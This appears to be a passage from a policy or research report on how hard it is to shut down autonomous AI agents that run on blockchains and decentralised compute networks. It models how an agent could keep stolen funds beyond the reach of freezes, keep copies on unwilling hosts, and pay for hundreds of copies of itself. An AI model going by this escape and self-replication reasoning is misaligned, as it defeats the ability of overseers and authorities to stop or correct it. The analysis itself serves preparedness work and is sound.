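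If a network freezes an AI agent's funds and someone restarts the agent from a saved copy, it will have lost its money but none of its abilities. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been copied. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to strengthen the security that protects weights.

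### Hosts that choose their own jobs

Some networks sell computing power or storage instead of keeping a ledger of payments. Hu and colleagues describe projects that pay people in tokens for contributing graphics processors, storage drives and other equipment. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) emphasises that anyone, including a program, can buy this computing power without opening an account or getting a company's consent.

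Hosts on these networks have less power than block producers to exclude a customer. A host can turn down a job, but even a majority of hosts cannot stop the others from taking it. If 900 of 1,000 hosts refuse an agent, the remaining 100 would be enough if it needs 20 machines but far too few if it needs 500.

Storage is harder still to deny, because one surviving copy is enough. Suppose ten hosts each hold a copy of an agent's files, and each independently has a 90% chance of deleting it when asked. The chance that at least one copy survives is:

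1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

A host may not know what program its machine is running. Many of the agents that Hu and colleagues describe run in sealed hardware, a part of the processor that keeps its contents secret even from the host. The host can refuse all sealed jobs, or any job paid for from a known address, but cannot inspect a program to judge whether it looks dangerous.

The owner can still switch the machine off, and if it held the agent's only keys, nobody could spend the agent's coins again. A careful builder would keep a backup of them. One interviewee's company manages keys for such agents under rules that may require one key holder, several signers or an on-chain vote. The authorities could also approach whoever has that control.

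Companies can cut off most current AI agents. A manager interviewed by Hu and colleagues pointed out that the models and the logic connecting them do not run on a blockchain, and that agents mostly deal with people on centralised platforms. People interviewed for *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* also said that truly autonomous operation was rare. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* is therefore too pessimistic about most current agents when it argues that responsibility for AI agents is spread over model providers, hardware makers, computing networks and token holders, none of whom can stop them.

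Builders also use "unstoppable" in a narrower sense than the word suggests. The agent in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* is called unstoppable because, on 2 August 2026, its developer permanently gave up the power to alter its on-chain programs. This prevents the developer from changing the agent's rules, but the chain's validators could still refuse its transactions.

If a computing market has its own blockchain, the validators may be able to cut an agent off from all of the market's hosts at once, which the hosts cannot do themselves. On Akash, for example, validators with more than two thirds of the stake could do this by rejecting every payment from the agent's address. The agent could then look for computing elsewhere, or for someone to pay on its behalf.

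### An agent with $10 million

Suppose an agent has $4 million in issuer-backed dollar tokens, $3 million in the coin of a chain with a freeze list, and $3 million in ether and bitcoin. How much it keeps depends on three things:

- k, the share of the money at addresses that investigators can identify
- p, the chance that the operators or issuer will act
- m, the share of those identified funds that the agent moves to safety first

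If V is the value of a holding, the average amount that survives is:

V × [1 − k × p × (1 − m)]

The table compares an agent that stole its money on the chain with one that earned it. The estimate that a quarter of the coins are moved before the chain acts is the only figure based directly on a past case, the Sui theft, in which the thief moved about 27%. The other percentages are guesses guided by the earlier cases.

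| | Agent that stole | Agent that earned |
|---|---|---|
| Money at identified addresses | 90% | 50% |
| Chance that issuers act | 95% | 70% |
| Chance that the chain with a freeze list acts | 80% | 10% |
| Chance that Ethereum or Bitcoin acts | 0% | 0% |
| Moved before issuers act | 10% | 10% |
| Moved before the chain acts | 25% | 25% |
| Dollar tokens left, of $4 million | $0.92 million | $2.74 million |
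| Freeze-list coins left, of $3 million | $1.38 million | $2.89 million |
| Ether and bitcoin left, of $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| **Total left** | **$5.30 million** | **$8.63 million** |

The calculation assumes that prices stay the same, that moving coins costs nothing, that no freeze leaks or gets lifted, and that the agent earns nothing afterwards. The totals are averages, so a single case would turn out better or worse for the agent. For instance, the thief would keep about $1 million of that $3 million if the chain froze the coins, and all of it if the chain did not.

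On these assumptions, the result depends more on how many addresses investigators can find than on whether the two largest networks, Ethereum and Bitcoin, agree to act. If investigators could identify only 45% of the stolen money instead of 90%, the thief would keep $7.65 million, or $2.35 million more. Persuading Ethereum and Bitcoin to act as readily as the chain with the freeze list would cost the thief only $1.62 million.

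The mix of coins matters even more. If the thief had only $500,000 in dollar tokens and the rest in ether and bitcoin, it would keep about $9.6 million. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that the new payment systems for agents run overwhelmingly on dollar tokens. An agent that saves in ether may have to keep buying dollar tokens to pay its bills, and an issuer could freeze each batch before the agent spends it.

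The thief's remaining $5.3 million could pay to run many copies of an AI agent. Qu and colleagues cite a model whose maker reports running costs of about $1 an hour in some configurations, or $8,760 a year. At that price, the money would pay for about 605 copies for a year. A more capable agent might cost $50 an hour, which would reduce the number to about twelve.
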